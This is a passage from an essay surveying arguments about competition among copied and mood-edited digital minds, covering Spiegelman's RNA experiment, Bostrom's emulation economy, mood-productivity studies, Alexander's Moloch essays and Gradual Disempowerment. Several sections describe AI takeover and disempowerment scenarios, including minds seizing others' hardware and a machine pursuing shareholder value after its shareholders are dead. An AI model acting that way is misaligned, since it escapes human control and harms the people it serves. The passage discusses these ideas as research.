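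| Nobody can copy the best workers | Bostrom's world of drudgery | Workers may be conscious, but without play |

Sotala took the first item from Scott Alexander and wasn't very worried about it. The third fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because people in permanent bliss would lose any competition with people who work. The danger there is that people would be tempted into bliss, not that competition would favor it. People who can rewrite their desires drop their hobbies because they no longer have to keep their old tastes, whereas copied workers lose theirs because hobbies take time.

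### Spiegelman's monster

Sotala's main comparison is with an RNA molecule called Spiegelman's monster. RNA carries genetic information in a chain of chemical units, or bases. Some viruses use it for their genes, including Qβ, which infects bacteria. Qβ normally needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies its RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) supplied the enzyme and the raw materials, so the RNA could be copied without those genes.

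They let the enzyme copy the RNA for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. They shortened the copying time in stages to five minutes, which favored the molecules that the enzyme finished first. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the last transfer, each molecule was 17% of its original length and the enzyme was assembling RNA 2.6 times as fast as at the start, so the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17).

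Sotala says the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220, but *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reports a drop from 3,600 to 550. The change took 74 transfers, each long enough for several rounds of copying, not 74 generations as Sotala writes. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes.

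### From a test tube to an economy

The experiment shows how quickly selection can remove something that has become useless, but the conditions were unusual, and Levisohn and Spiegelman later varied them. When they cut one raw material to a hundredth of its normal level, they obtained RNA of almost the same length that doubled every 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 for an earlier strain. Another strain evolved resistance to a chemical that interferes with copying. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* quotes Spiegelman's conclusion that, before cells existed, selection could have pushed such molecules toward "greater and greater length and complexity".

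Uploads would also have to pay for their own hardware, whereas Spiegelman supplied his RNA with the enzyme it needed. A closer comparison is the experiment in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022), where the RNA had to carry the gene for the enzyme. Short parasites without the gene appeared, but they depended on longer molecules that had it. After 240 rounds of five hours each, three lineages with the gene and two parasitic ones coexisted. The enzyme from one lineage could copy all five. Two further runs, started from round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages.

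This suggests that competition can preserve complexity when complexity is useful. It is less reassuring about enjoyment, since Bostrom's uninhabited society would also be complex.

In the test tube, each extra base delayed the finished copy, so useless genes were always a burden. An upload's love of music, by contrast, would add almost nothing to the time it takes to copy her, and would become a disadvantage only if she spent working hours on it. In living things, even a trait that does no harm can decay, because selection no longer removes the random mutations that damage it. Biologists have proposed this as another explanation for blind cave fish. Uploads could prevent such decay by checking their copies for errors. A pleasure that took up no working time would then be in danger mainly from deliberate editing, including edits made for some other purpose.

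The biggest difference is that minds, unlike molecules, can plan. They could see where a competition was heading and agree to stop it, perhaps with inspection teams like Shulman's. But foresight could also speed up the loss, if minds delete a taste before it becomes a handicap. The RNA experiment can't show which is more likely. Sotala doubted that a singleton would work, and expected humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his lifetime.

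### Replies to Sotala

One commenter on Sotala's blog pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction, and that future minds might prefer what they have become. Another compared the RNA to Tierra, a computer simulation of evolving programs in which a carefully written replicator also shrank quickly, and then further as parasites evolved. Tierra's programs, the commenter added, had nothing to do but reproduce and so had no values to lose, and the same is true of the RNA.

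On LessWrong, a reader asked what would be so bad about people gradually changing into something better adapted, for example by replacing their brains with artificial ones. Sotala replied that this wouldn't be particularly bad, because it would leave most of the limits in place. He feared replicators that cared only about copying themselves and might not be conscious. The reader answered that people today can't judge such beings, just as an alien might wrongly take humans for mere replicators. Someone else replied that the alien would be mistaken. Sotala was describing a hypothetical future, so he could stipulate what its inhabitants were like.

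The longest objection in the LessWrong discussion was that people would never choose this future. They would get bored if they outsourced all their thinking, so they would play games or take up challenging work. Many would become artists, and children could reverse changes their parents had made. The commenter also asked how drudgery could survive in a world with such advanced computers. That is a good question, and Bostrom's scenario has the same weakness. The rest of the objection depends on people keeping their present desires, including the dislike of boredom, after they learn to edit them. The commenter also overlooked the minority who would choose differently and copy themselves.

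Another reader, a programmer, expected a singleton whatever anyone did, and thought people could choose only which one they got. Once minds need only computing power to reproduce, the reader argued, killing other minds and taking their hardware becomes a fast way to multiply. The reader didn't believe that computer security could ever be good enough to prevent this.

Others asked Sotala why he had so little hope for AI designed to share human values. He answered that if AI improved very suddenly, its designers would have to take the time to be careful and still finish first. If it improved slowly, many AIs would compete, and the kind of evolution he had described would begin anyway.

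## Bostrom, 2014: employers choose how their workers feel

In 2004, Bostrom described a future of endless drudgery but did not say how the workers would feel about it. He took up that question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers multipolar outcomes, in which many powers compete and none controls the rest. In the section *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he argued that emulations would feel whatever made them most profitable to their owners, and that nobody yet knows what that would be.

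The chapter assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little and property rights are secure. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for an online reading group, Bostrom expected human wages to fall to about the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live, with all income going to the owners of capital. The group's next summary, *Superintelligence 18*, adds that emulations might live much like slaves, and that owners would often find it convenient to copy one for a task and switch it off afterwards. The uploaded lawyer in Hanson's 1994 example also faced low wages, but nobody could rewrite her feelings.

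### Mood as a business decision

A human employer can make work feel more pleasant only indirectly, for example with shorter shifts or better food. The owner of an emulation could directly change its hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are) with the digital equivalent of a drug or brain surgery. Bostrom concludes that it would be a mistake to guess an emulation's mood from its living conditions, since it might feel wonderful while working around the clock or dreadful in comfortable surroundings. Owners who want the highest return would choose the mood that makes an emulation most productive in each job.

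Suppose an emulation costs $9,700 a year to run (an invented figure), and one owner has a negotiator and an invoice checker.

| Mood | Negotiator's earnings | Profit | Checker's earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | $9,800 | $100 | $10,100 | $400 |
| Neutral | $10,000 | $300 | $10,000 | $300 |
| Joyful | $10,200 | $500 | $9,900 | $200 |

The owner makes the negotiator joyful and the checker anxious. Anxiety raises the checker's output by only 1% but the profit by a third, because running costs take nearly all the revenue. An owner who felt sorry for the checker could keep it joyful and still make $200 a year. If competition for hardware then raised the running cost to $9,950, that owner would lose $50 a year, while a rival with an anxious checker would still make $150.

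The argument requires that owners can adjust workers' moods without ruining their skills. Most edits might do damage, as Shulman expected, but owners could keep the few that worked. The argument also requires that owners are free to choose, so it would fail if a law or an enforceable contract guaranteed workers a decent mood.

Pleasant feelings would not restore what the drudges Bostrom described in 2004 had lost. An owner could give a worker that checks invoices a steady contentment unrelated to its work, or could make it love checking invoices for its own sake. Only the second change would create non-instrumental pleasure, and neither would give the worker friends or music. Bostrom notes that a world of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds, though he thinks any plausible judgment would take their feelings into account.

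### Why human happiness is weak evidence

In the worldwide surveys Bostrom cites, most respondents describe themselves as "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings find an average net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both averages are about three-quarters of the way up their scales. People in richer countries score modestly higher.

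Bostrom uses these figures to estimate how people feel during working hours, but they come from questions about life in general, which may make work look better than it is. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, cite research that ranks work among the unhappiest daily activities in the United States and Britain. When they asked British call center workers each week how happy they had felt, the workers most often chose the saddest of five faces. American call center workers were more cheerful in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022), where 70% of the answers to a daily question were "good" or "unstoppable".

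Better figures on past happiness would not settle how happy emulations would be, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may not help modified emulations in virtual reality. Bostrom makes this point in reply to a possible optimistic argument that if people have been at least moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, that level of happiness must have been useful, and it might be useful to emulations too. He hopes emulations will be as happy as past workers, but has seen no compelling reason to expect it.

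Bostrom also suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a social signal. A cheerful person appears healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which could make them more popular. If selection favored cheerfulness as a signal, human brains may now be happier than they need to be to find food and avoid danger. Owners of emulations would have no reason to keep this extra happiness unless cheerfulness still impressed someone. The owners themselves could judge copies by testing them. Customers might still respond to a smile, but an emulation could perhaps smile without feeling cheerful, as many service workers do.

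### Paradise or treadmill

Bostrom describes a grim possibility and a joyful one, and claims only that nobody can rule out either. Joyful minds might use more energy than gloomy ones and be more prone to flights of fancy, which employers may not want in most workers. The most productive attitude could be a sullen or anxious determination to get on with the job and avoid mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running up a steep treadmill, gasping for air and wishing they had never been born. Their next break is 49 years away and will also be their death. He thinks a future like this could be far worse than the poverty of the past, because people today seldom work as hard as they can, and it sometimes hurts when they do.

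On the hopeful side, emulations wouldn't have to suffer injury or sickness. Virtual surroundings may cost very little, so they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside insect-free lagoons. More importantly, if workers do most jobs best in a state of "joyful eagerness", the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

The treadmill example shows how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it is. A runner feels pain because the body is short of oxygen and could be injured, but an emulation has no such body to protect. The emulation's owner would keep the pain only if it made the emulation work harder or if removing it also removed something useful.

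Bostrom recommends two safeguards. The first is that someone should keep the power to intervene if the economy drifts toward misery, which would require an authority stronger than the owners. The second is that emulations should be able to choose death if life becomes permanently worse than not existing. This would give owners a reason to keep their workers' lives bearable, since losing a worker halfway through a job is expensive. But an owner who can edit moods might also be able to remove the wish to die. Even if the law forbade that, the owner could replace each worker that chose death with a fresh copy, which might suffer for just as long before making the same choice.

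### What mood does to human workers

Economists have measured how mood affects output, which offers a partial test of Bostrom's claim that the most productive mood is unknown. *Happiness and Productivity* (Sgroi, 2015) describes experiments that Sgroi, Andrew Oswald and Eugenio Proto ran with more than 700 participants at the University of Warwick. They showed some students ten minutes of comedy, which raised reported happiness by about one point on a seven-point scale. The students then had ten minutes to add as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and their pay depended on how many they got right. The happier students solved about 12% more. They attempted more sums, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Free chocolate, fruit and drinks also raised output. In a separate experiment, students who had recently experienced a bereavement or serious illness in the family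 solved fewer sums.

Outside the laboratory, cause and effect are harder to separate. Good sales can make a worker happy, and a rush of calls can raise sales while making the worker miserable. Bellet and colleagues used the British weather to get around this. They followed sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centers for six months in 2017 and 2018. Some buildings had glass walls and others had almost no windows, so gloomy weather affected mood much more in some than in others. Customers called from all over the country, so local rain had little effect on who called or what they wanted.

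A typical increase in visible bad weather lowered happiness by about 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale and sales by about 2.6%, or roughly 13% per point of happiness. Bellet and colleagues estimate the effect at about three extra sales a week, on an average of 25, though their margin of error ranges from less than one extra sale to almost six. A simple comparison of each worker's happier and unhappier weeks gives only about 1.4% per point.

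Happier workers made most of their extra sales by persuading more callers to buy, not by working longer, so the benefit was largest where social skill mattered. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) reports a benefit of nearly 20% per point of happiness for complex tasks such as negotiating contracts and selling bundles of products. Bellet and colleagues found a negligible effect for routine order taking.

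Coviello and colleagues used a similar method and found the opposite. They studied 2,720 workers at nine American call centers, and treated rain and the previous day's result for the local sports team as outside influences on mood. A one-point improvement on a five-point mood scale reduced the calls a worker answered by 0.9 to 1.3 an hour, from an average of 7.1. Workers in a good mood spent more time off the phone, while the length of their calls and customer satisfaction did not change.

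Pay may explain much of the disagreement. The loss was concentrated among American workers on fixed wages, while the few whose pay depended almost entirely on performance seemed to answer more calls when they felt better. Coviello and colleagues note that 70% of the British workers received a large performance bonus. They suggest that people on fixed wages work mainly because they fear losing their jobs, and that a good mood makes them less afraid. Another possibility is that cheerful workers chat more unless it reduces their earnings.

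Together, the studies support Bostrom's caution. Good or bad moods can be useful in the same kind of office, depending on the task and the pay, so one mood is unlikely to suit a whole economy. If simple programs took over routine work, conscious workers might keep mainly the jobs in which the British study found that happiness helps. But if owners motivated them with the threat of deletion, the American result suggests that fear might be more profitable than cheerfulness.

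### What these studies can't show about edited minds

The natural changes in mood were tiny. Rain lowered the American workers' mood by less than 0.04 points, so the estimate for a full point is extrapolated from a change about 27 times smaller. An owner could make much larger changes and keep them in place for years. The most productive state might be one that no call center worker has ever experienced.

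Human moods also combine several things that someone editing a mind might be able to separate. The comedy clip made students feel better and try harder, but an owner might find a way to produce the extra effort without the good feeling, or with a bad one. The experiments show that pleasure and effort can rise together in an ordinary brain, but not that one requires the other.

Unhappy human workers can also leave. Coviello and colleagues stress that their result gives firms no reason to make staff miserable, partly because a firm that did so permanently would lose its workers to competitors. Bostrom's emulations might be unable to leave. The studies also average over people with different temperaments, whereas an owner of emulations could find the one worker who performs best when anxious and copy it a million times.

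### Motivation without pleasure or pain

Up to this point in Bostrom's scenario, the workers still have human feelings. He expects the age of emulations to give way eventually to an age of artificial intelligence, unless engineers build artificial intelligence first. Pleasure and pain might then disappear altogether. Animals learn through rewards and punishments they feel, but a more advanced machine could use a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The machine would predict the results of each action and choose the action with the highest expected score.

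A delivery machine, for example, might value a successful delivery at 10 points. A fast route succeeds 90% of the time and uses fuel worth 2 points, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7. A slow route succeeds 60% of the time and uses fuel worth 0.5 points, so its expected score is 5.5. The machine takes the fast route, and it doesn't need to feel anything good or bad to make that choice.

Bostrom says only that feelings "may not be the most effective motivation system" for such an agent. Whether they are depends partly on how well the agent predicts, because built-in likings can help an agent that makes mistakes, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. But even a machine with such likings might not feel them. On the other hand, someone who thinks that any mind feels satisfaction when it achieves a goal would not expect a utility function to eliminate pleasure.

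A strict hedonist would consider a world without pleasure or pain a terrible waste if the alternative was joyful eagerness, but a great improvement on the treadmill.

### "A Disneyland with no children"

Bostrom finally suggests that the workers might not be conscious at all. He considers this most plausible for artificial intelligence structured very differently from the human mind. But this could happen even if the first digital workers were conscious emulations, because competition could replace them with artificial minds or lead them to modify themselves until little of the original human design was left.

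In 2004, Bostrom had described how outsourcing could eliminate consciousness. In his 2014 account, a long series of upgrades could do the same. An owner who measured only output would not notice if an upgrade removed a worker's consciousness, and there is no agreed test that would reveal the loss. The argument assumes that some unconscious design can do all the work at least as cheaply as a conscious one, and that nobody with enough power insists on keeping consciousness.

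The resulting society would be full of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit". Bostrom calls it "a Disneyland with no children". The image became well known among people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander replied to it in 2014, and Raemon (2022), in *Takeoff & Takeover*, used it to open a section of a collection of LessWrong essays.

Even if all workers were unconscious, someone could still benefit from their work. Under the chapter's assumptions, people who own capital become rich, and machines that feel nothing could serve them without anyone suffering. Bostrom had welcomed a similar arrangement in 2004. For nobody to benefit, the owners must also die out, lose their property or become unconscious themselves. The chapter's assumption of secure property rights must therefore fail at some point, or the owners must give up consciousness voluntarily.

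In later online discussions, some readers argued that the machines' goals matter more than whether they are conscious. Unconscious machines that shared human goals could still work out what is valuable and fill the world with it, while conscious machines with alien goals might create nothing of value. This reply applies best to a few powerful machines that can choose what to build. In Bostrom's economy, competition could prevent even well-meaning machines from spending much on anyone's happiness.

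### How early readers responded

The chapter attracted less attention than the rest of the book. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an early academic review, focused on how quickly one system might overtake all others and how people could control it.

The reading group discussed the passage on mood in January 2015. One commenter, apparently Hanson, objected to the comparison with slavery. The commenter argued that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and that poor emulations would have no hunger or sickness and would live in surroundings luxurious by today's standards. Someone replied that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose to those who thought only about work. The first commenter answered that a place can be luxurious without being distracting. A pleasant view that takes no attention would indeed hardly reduce a worker's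 output, but it could also add only so much to the worker's happiness.

Another reader doubted that owners would be free to do as they pleased. The reader argued that the society that first creates emulations will probably be the richest in history, and that richer societies have taken ethical principles more seriously. Someone replied that sharing a principle is much easier than coordinating to act on it. A few owners who ignored the principle could still gain an advantage, as in the example of the anxious checker.

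A third proposal was to treat a person and all their copies as one legal unit, with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income. Each unit would decide how many members it could afford. This might also change who controls mood, because copies would be setting the feelings of people very much like themselves. Other readers pointed out that a unit could abuse its own members, and that outsiders would find it hard to decide what counted as abuse.

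The organizer also asked how anyone could learn whether happiness and consciousness would survive in such different futures. One answer was to do an enormous amount of neuroscience, because nobody understands their physical basis well enough to predict which other systems would have them.

### Deep Utopia: the same tools without the employers

Bostrom later considered editable minds in less harsh conditions. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses what people might owe to digital minds, starting from the premise that many moral intuitions rely on facts about human nature that need not hold for such minds. It focuses on minds that might have stronger claims to resources than any human. If mood is adjustable, a future society might have to decide both how to prevent misery and how much to spend on minds that benefit enormously from small amounts.

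Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* supposes that humanity has successfully dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. The abstract of *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls the remaining threat "existentialist" rather than existential. In this scenario, machines do all the necessary work, and according to the book's description in *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*, human effort no longer has any practical purpose. Human nature has also become "entirely malleable", so people can change what they want and how they feel.

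*Deep Utopia* reverses the problem of the emulation economy, where every activity has to be economically productive and enjoyment survives only if it helps. The people it imagines don't need to produce anything, so whatever they do, they do for its own sake. They might then miss having a reason to make an effort. Bostrom is optimistic overall, and suggests that immense pleasure and other good things could make up for some loss of meaning.

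People could also use mood editing to create purposes. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and edits their own mood if they can't keep the pledge naturally. This gives the climber a real reason to reach the summit. Alexander finds such solutions a little gimmicky. The scheme relies on the same power over feelings that the owner of the anxious checker has, but here the person who risks being sad has chosen that risk.

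*Deep Utopia* describes what editable minds could gain if they controlled the editing and did not have to compete. It does not explain how they would reach that state from the economy in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where a worker that spent the day climbing a virtual mountain would soon lose its hardware to one that kept working.

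## Alexander, 2014: races to the bottom as a general pattern

Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom each relied on a particular technology, such as one for copying lawyers' minds or one that lets owners adjust a worker's mood. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argued that people can lose what they value in the same way wherever competition is intense enough, even if nobody can copy or edit a mind.

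Alexander describes a pattern in which people compete for one thing, such as money, votes or territory. Someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they value, and the others have to do the same or lose. Once everyone has done this, nobody is ahead and the thing they gave up is gone. Political scientists use the phrase "race to the bottom" for governments that keep cutting taxes and regulations to attract one another's businesses, and Alexander applies it to every such case. He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who took it from an ancient god of child sacrifice.

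In one of Alexander's examples, families compete for houses near good schools. Families with two working parents can bid more, so prices rise until most families need two incomes to buy the houses they could once have bought with one. In other examples, the competition is too weak to reduce anyone to subsistence but still causes waste. If one scientist adopts stricter statistical methods and others don't, that scientist will get fewer striking results, so scientists keep using the weaker methods.

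He also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody dares to stop. The citizens keep it going by enforcing the rules on each other, without any competition. Enforcement can therefore preserve a terrible custom as easily as a good one, which is a problem for Alexander because his remedy depends on enforcement.

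### The rats who stopped making art

The first rats on an island find more plants than they can eat, so they laze about and make art. Each rat has a dozen children, and within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed. Some of each new generation now die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

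Competition eliminates other values too. A sect that limits couples to two children is crowded out by larger families. A sect that takes up cannibalism may take over. When rat scientists warn that the island's nuts are running out, the rats who ration themselves lose to those who don't. Alexander says real evolution is not quite this harsh.

Like the example of players and toilers, the story assumes that the activity uses more resources than it brings in. One reader objected that animals get their tastes from competition, so the rats would have had no reason to arrive on the island with a love of art. This is a fair criticism of the story, but it does little to weaken the argument about posthuman minds, because they might inherit tastes from a time when those tastes were useful.

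### A game for two rats

The same trap can arise between two rats. In this invented example, they compete for 10 units of food, and each values making art as much as 3 units. If both or neither make art, they split the food equally. If only one makes art, the other uses the time it saves to take 9 units, leaving 1 for the artist.

| | B makes art | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A makes art | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 9 |
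| A stops | A gets 9, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by stopping, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stop and get 5 each, although they would have had 8 each if neither had stopped. They eat as much as before but have lost the art. The entry *Moloch* on the website LessWrong describes this kind of trap as a bad Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

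The rats in this game would keep making art if they loved it more. If art were worth 5 units to each rat, each would get 10 when both made it, and neither would give that up for 9. But natural selection here depends only on food. A rat that makes art while its rival doesn't gets 1 unit of food, and may starve however much it enjoys composing. Caring more about a pleasure can therefore protect it when individuals choose how to live, but not when only the best-fed survive.

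### What slows the race

Alexander gives four reasons why people haven't already sunk to subsistence, and he expects technology to weaken all of them.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it feast until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period of plenty, which Hanson calls the "dream time", and can spend time on art and philosophy without being outcompeted. Minds that copy themselves could use up the surplus much faster than human families can.

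Physical limits also restrain races to the bottom. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient owners commonly paid their slaves, treated them well and often freed them, because force is a poor way to get complicated work done. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep or relieve stress, and the mood editing that Bostrom imagined, would let owners be cruel with less loss of work.

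Competition can also reward those who please customers or citizens. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to make coffee good enough that Americans keep buying it and treat its workers well enough that they stay. It protects them only while it needs to. If a pesticide raises the yield but makes customers sick, the plantation can use it until someone finds out. If five people want each job, it can cut wages, and if a robot picks coffee more cheaply, it can fire everyone. Politicians likewise have to win votes, but better propaganda could help them win without governing well.

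Alexander considers coordination the only good reason of the four. Laws, religions, guilds and friendships can deter people from joining a race. The internet helps people organize, but other technologies let them trade in ways that no government can trace or stop. A society that protects its values still has to keep up with foreign armies and economies. People could not coordinate against a superintelligent machine stronger than all of them combined.

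Alexander's solution is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe, a superintelligence that shares human values and can suppress all competition. This is a version of Bostrom's singleton. Alexander also considers monarchy, reasoning that a king has already won every competition. Several readers replied that a king must keep his generals and officials loyal, so he never stops competing for his throne. This objection would not apply to a machine that needed no supporters, but such a machine could still oppress people permanently, a danger Bostrom conceded.

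### Giving up an activity without losing the taste for it

Races to the bottom can happen without anyone engineering a motive. A parent who takes a second job may still want more time with the children, and a factory owner who pays low wages may wish he could afford higher ones. Both have stopped acting on something they value, but could start again if competition eased.

Alexander writes that a sacrificed value is "gone forever", but he also imagines some of the rats who had abandoned art reaching an empty island and creating masterpieces again. They could do so only if their love of art had survived generations without use. It might have, since only making art, and not the desire to make it, left them with less food. But a taste that no longer affects survival can also decay, as the eyes of cave fish did.

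Alexander feared that emulations able to rewrite themselves would erase even the desire for art and love. This would be much harder to reverse than if they had only stopped painting, for example, because an emulation without the desire to paint would see no reason to start again in better times.

### New life in an empty economy

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), published two and a half weeks before the Moloch essay, Alexander looked for a "very faint glimmer of hope" in the society that Bostrom called a Disneyland with no children. He warned readers that the second half of the essay should have been a science fiction story.

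Alexander starts with an economy in which every agent always makes the most profitable move. Agents that occasionally accept a loss for the sake of a principle die out in the first million years. Technology eventually reaches its physical limits and stops changing. He pictures the agents as tiny, extremely fast and almost entirely driven by reflex. Scientists who captured a one-meter sphere of them might not recognize them as agents, and would instead write down the laws the sphere seemed to follow, as if they had found a new kind of matter.

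Matter that follows fixed laws can form complicated patterns. So can the cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell switches on or off according to a few simple rules about its neighbors. Some arrangements of cells can even copy themselves. If patterns of trade also copied themselves, with variations, they could evolve and perhaps eventually think. None of the trading agents would have to sacrifice anything, because each would still be making its most profitable move. The new beings might study the laws of their world for their entire existence without learning that those laws came from an economy.

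Alexander also suggests that the whole economy might come to resemble an organism, as an ant colony does. The new beings might then build an economy of their own and fall into the same trap at a higher level.

Alexander's suggestion differs from other replies to Bostrom because consciousness could return without being useful to any competitor. But people had to design the self-copying patterns in Conway's Game of Life with great care, and Alexander gives no evidence that trade would produce such a pattern by chance. The patterns would also need laws that stay the same for a very long time, so they could hardly evolve while the economy was still inventing things. If they did evolve and could feel, they might have pleasures of their own, but human music and friendship would still be lost.

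### Companies that serve only each other

In 2016, Alexander described a different way an economy could end up without people. *Ascended Economy?* expands on an idea from his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

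Software then replaces the inventor and the chief executive, robots replace the workers, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the company sells its batteries only to trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change raises profits, and by the end the company serves no human purpose. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep growing and even spread into space without benefiting anyone.

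Nobody's motives change in this scenario. The workers keep their tastes and lose their jobs to machines that never had any.

In the simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses the robots to mine steel. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each robot mines enough steel in its lifetime to build 1.1 new ones. A thousand robots would become about 2,600 after ten generations. If each mined enough for only 0.9, the companies would slowly run out of robots and steel.

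Alexander was not sure such a loop could ever start. People found companies to sell things to other people, or to supply companies that do, so nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. People also own the funds that own the companies. He could think only of accidental ways for a loop to start, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Small errors could also build up along a chain of suppliers. If each of 100 companies passed on 99% of what people wanted, only about 37% would reach the end.

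The first reader to comment argued that no company can replace consumers. Even if nearly everyone became unemployed, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things. The economy would then produce absurd luxuries, such as Alexander's example of glacier water from Pluto, but somebody would enjoy them. Against this kind of optimism, Alexander argues that a machine instructed to maximize shareholder value might pursue that goal even if the shareholders were dead. He didn't expect this future anyway, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

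### Is competition really this fierce?

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the Moloch essay in 2019 with *Moloch Hasn't Won*, which traced this kind of despair to an instinct that people must make any sacrifice that would make them more competitive, because someone else will if they don't. That would be true under perfect competition, but most real competition is far from perfect. He observed that kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break, and that poisons don't keep getting into the coffee.

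*slaying alexanders moloch*, on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. In the game above, that would not be enough. A rat that gives 5% of the weight to its rival's payoff values making art together at 8 and stopping alone at 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 4, or 8.75. But the same rat would keep making art if the gain from stopping were small enough, for example if stopping brought in 3.1 extra units of food instead of 4.

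Another reader pointed out that people usually face the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose each rat makes art until the other stops, and then never makes it again. A rat that stops gets 9 once and 5 in every later round, while a rat that continues gets 8 every time. If p is the chance of another round, continuing is at least as good when:

8 ≥ 9 × (1 − p) + 5 × p

This holds whenever p is 25% or more. The threat works because each rat can see what the other does and respond. But among ten thousand rats, one that stops making art barely affects any of the others, and they may never find out which one it was.

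In Very Bad Wizards' *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords* (2021), a philosopher and a psychologist asked whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich and Robert Frank. Henrich studies how groups develop and pass on customs, including cooperative ones. Frank has argued that emotions such as guilt make people keep promises even when they would gain by cheating, and that this makes them more attractive partners.

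Alexander could accept most of this as a description of the present, since he lists coordination among the things that now slow races to the bottom. His critics have better evidence about how people behave today than about how minds that can delete their own guilt would behave.

### Slack

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander later gave a reason why intense competition can be self-defeating. He borrows Mowshowitz's term "slack" for freedom from competitive pressure and imagines a planet of blind animals where an eye has three parts that must evolve one after another. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more, and none helps until all three are in place. Under perfect competition, any animal with one part dies out, so eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, a few such animals may survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest. With no competition, eyes might appear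 but wouldn't spread, so the animals do best with an intermediate level of competition.

No animal can create slack by itself, because one that competes less hard loses. A group can create it if the group has rules that bind its members and has to compete with other groups. Alexander's example is academic tenure. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an ordinary researcher produces work worth 5 points a year, while an ambitious one produces nothing for three years and then a discovery worth 30. After four years, the ambitious researcher is ahead, 30 points to 20. A university that reviews its staff every year will have fired her before then, and a more patient university will get the discovery.

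Such rules are hard to produce by selection alone. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists removed insect groups that grew too large, hoping that the rest would evolve smaller families. He reports that the insects became cannibals instead. In that 1976 study, cannibalism was only one of several ways the beetles came to limit their numbers, so the result is less grim than he makes it sound.

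A company of emulations might similarly give its researchers years of free time if companies that did so made more discoveries. This leisure would be safer than the card games in Hanson's lawyer example, because it wouldn't have to make every worker more productive or produce results within a year. But competition between companies would still determine which workers get it. An emulation that checks invoices has no great discovery to make, so its employer would gain nothing by giving it free time. And if rival companies learned to make discoveries without free time, the researchers would lose theirs too.

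### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop Alexander's point about customers and citizens into an argument about AI, and cite him for the idea that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because these systems can't function without human participation. In the US, for example, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, companies and governments will face pressure to replace people, and will lose to their competitors if they refuse.

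They add that efforts to slow the process in one area can speed it up in another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but it would then no longer depend on its citizens' work or taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens.

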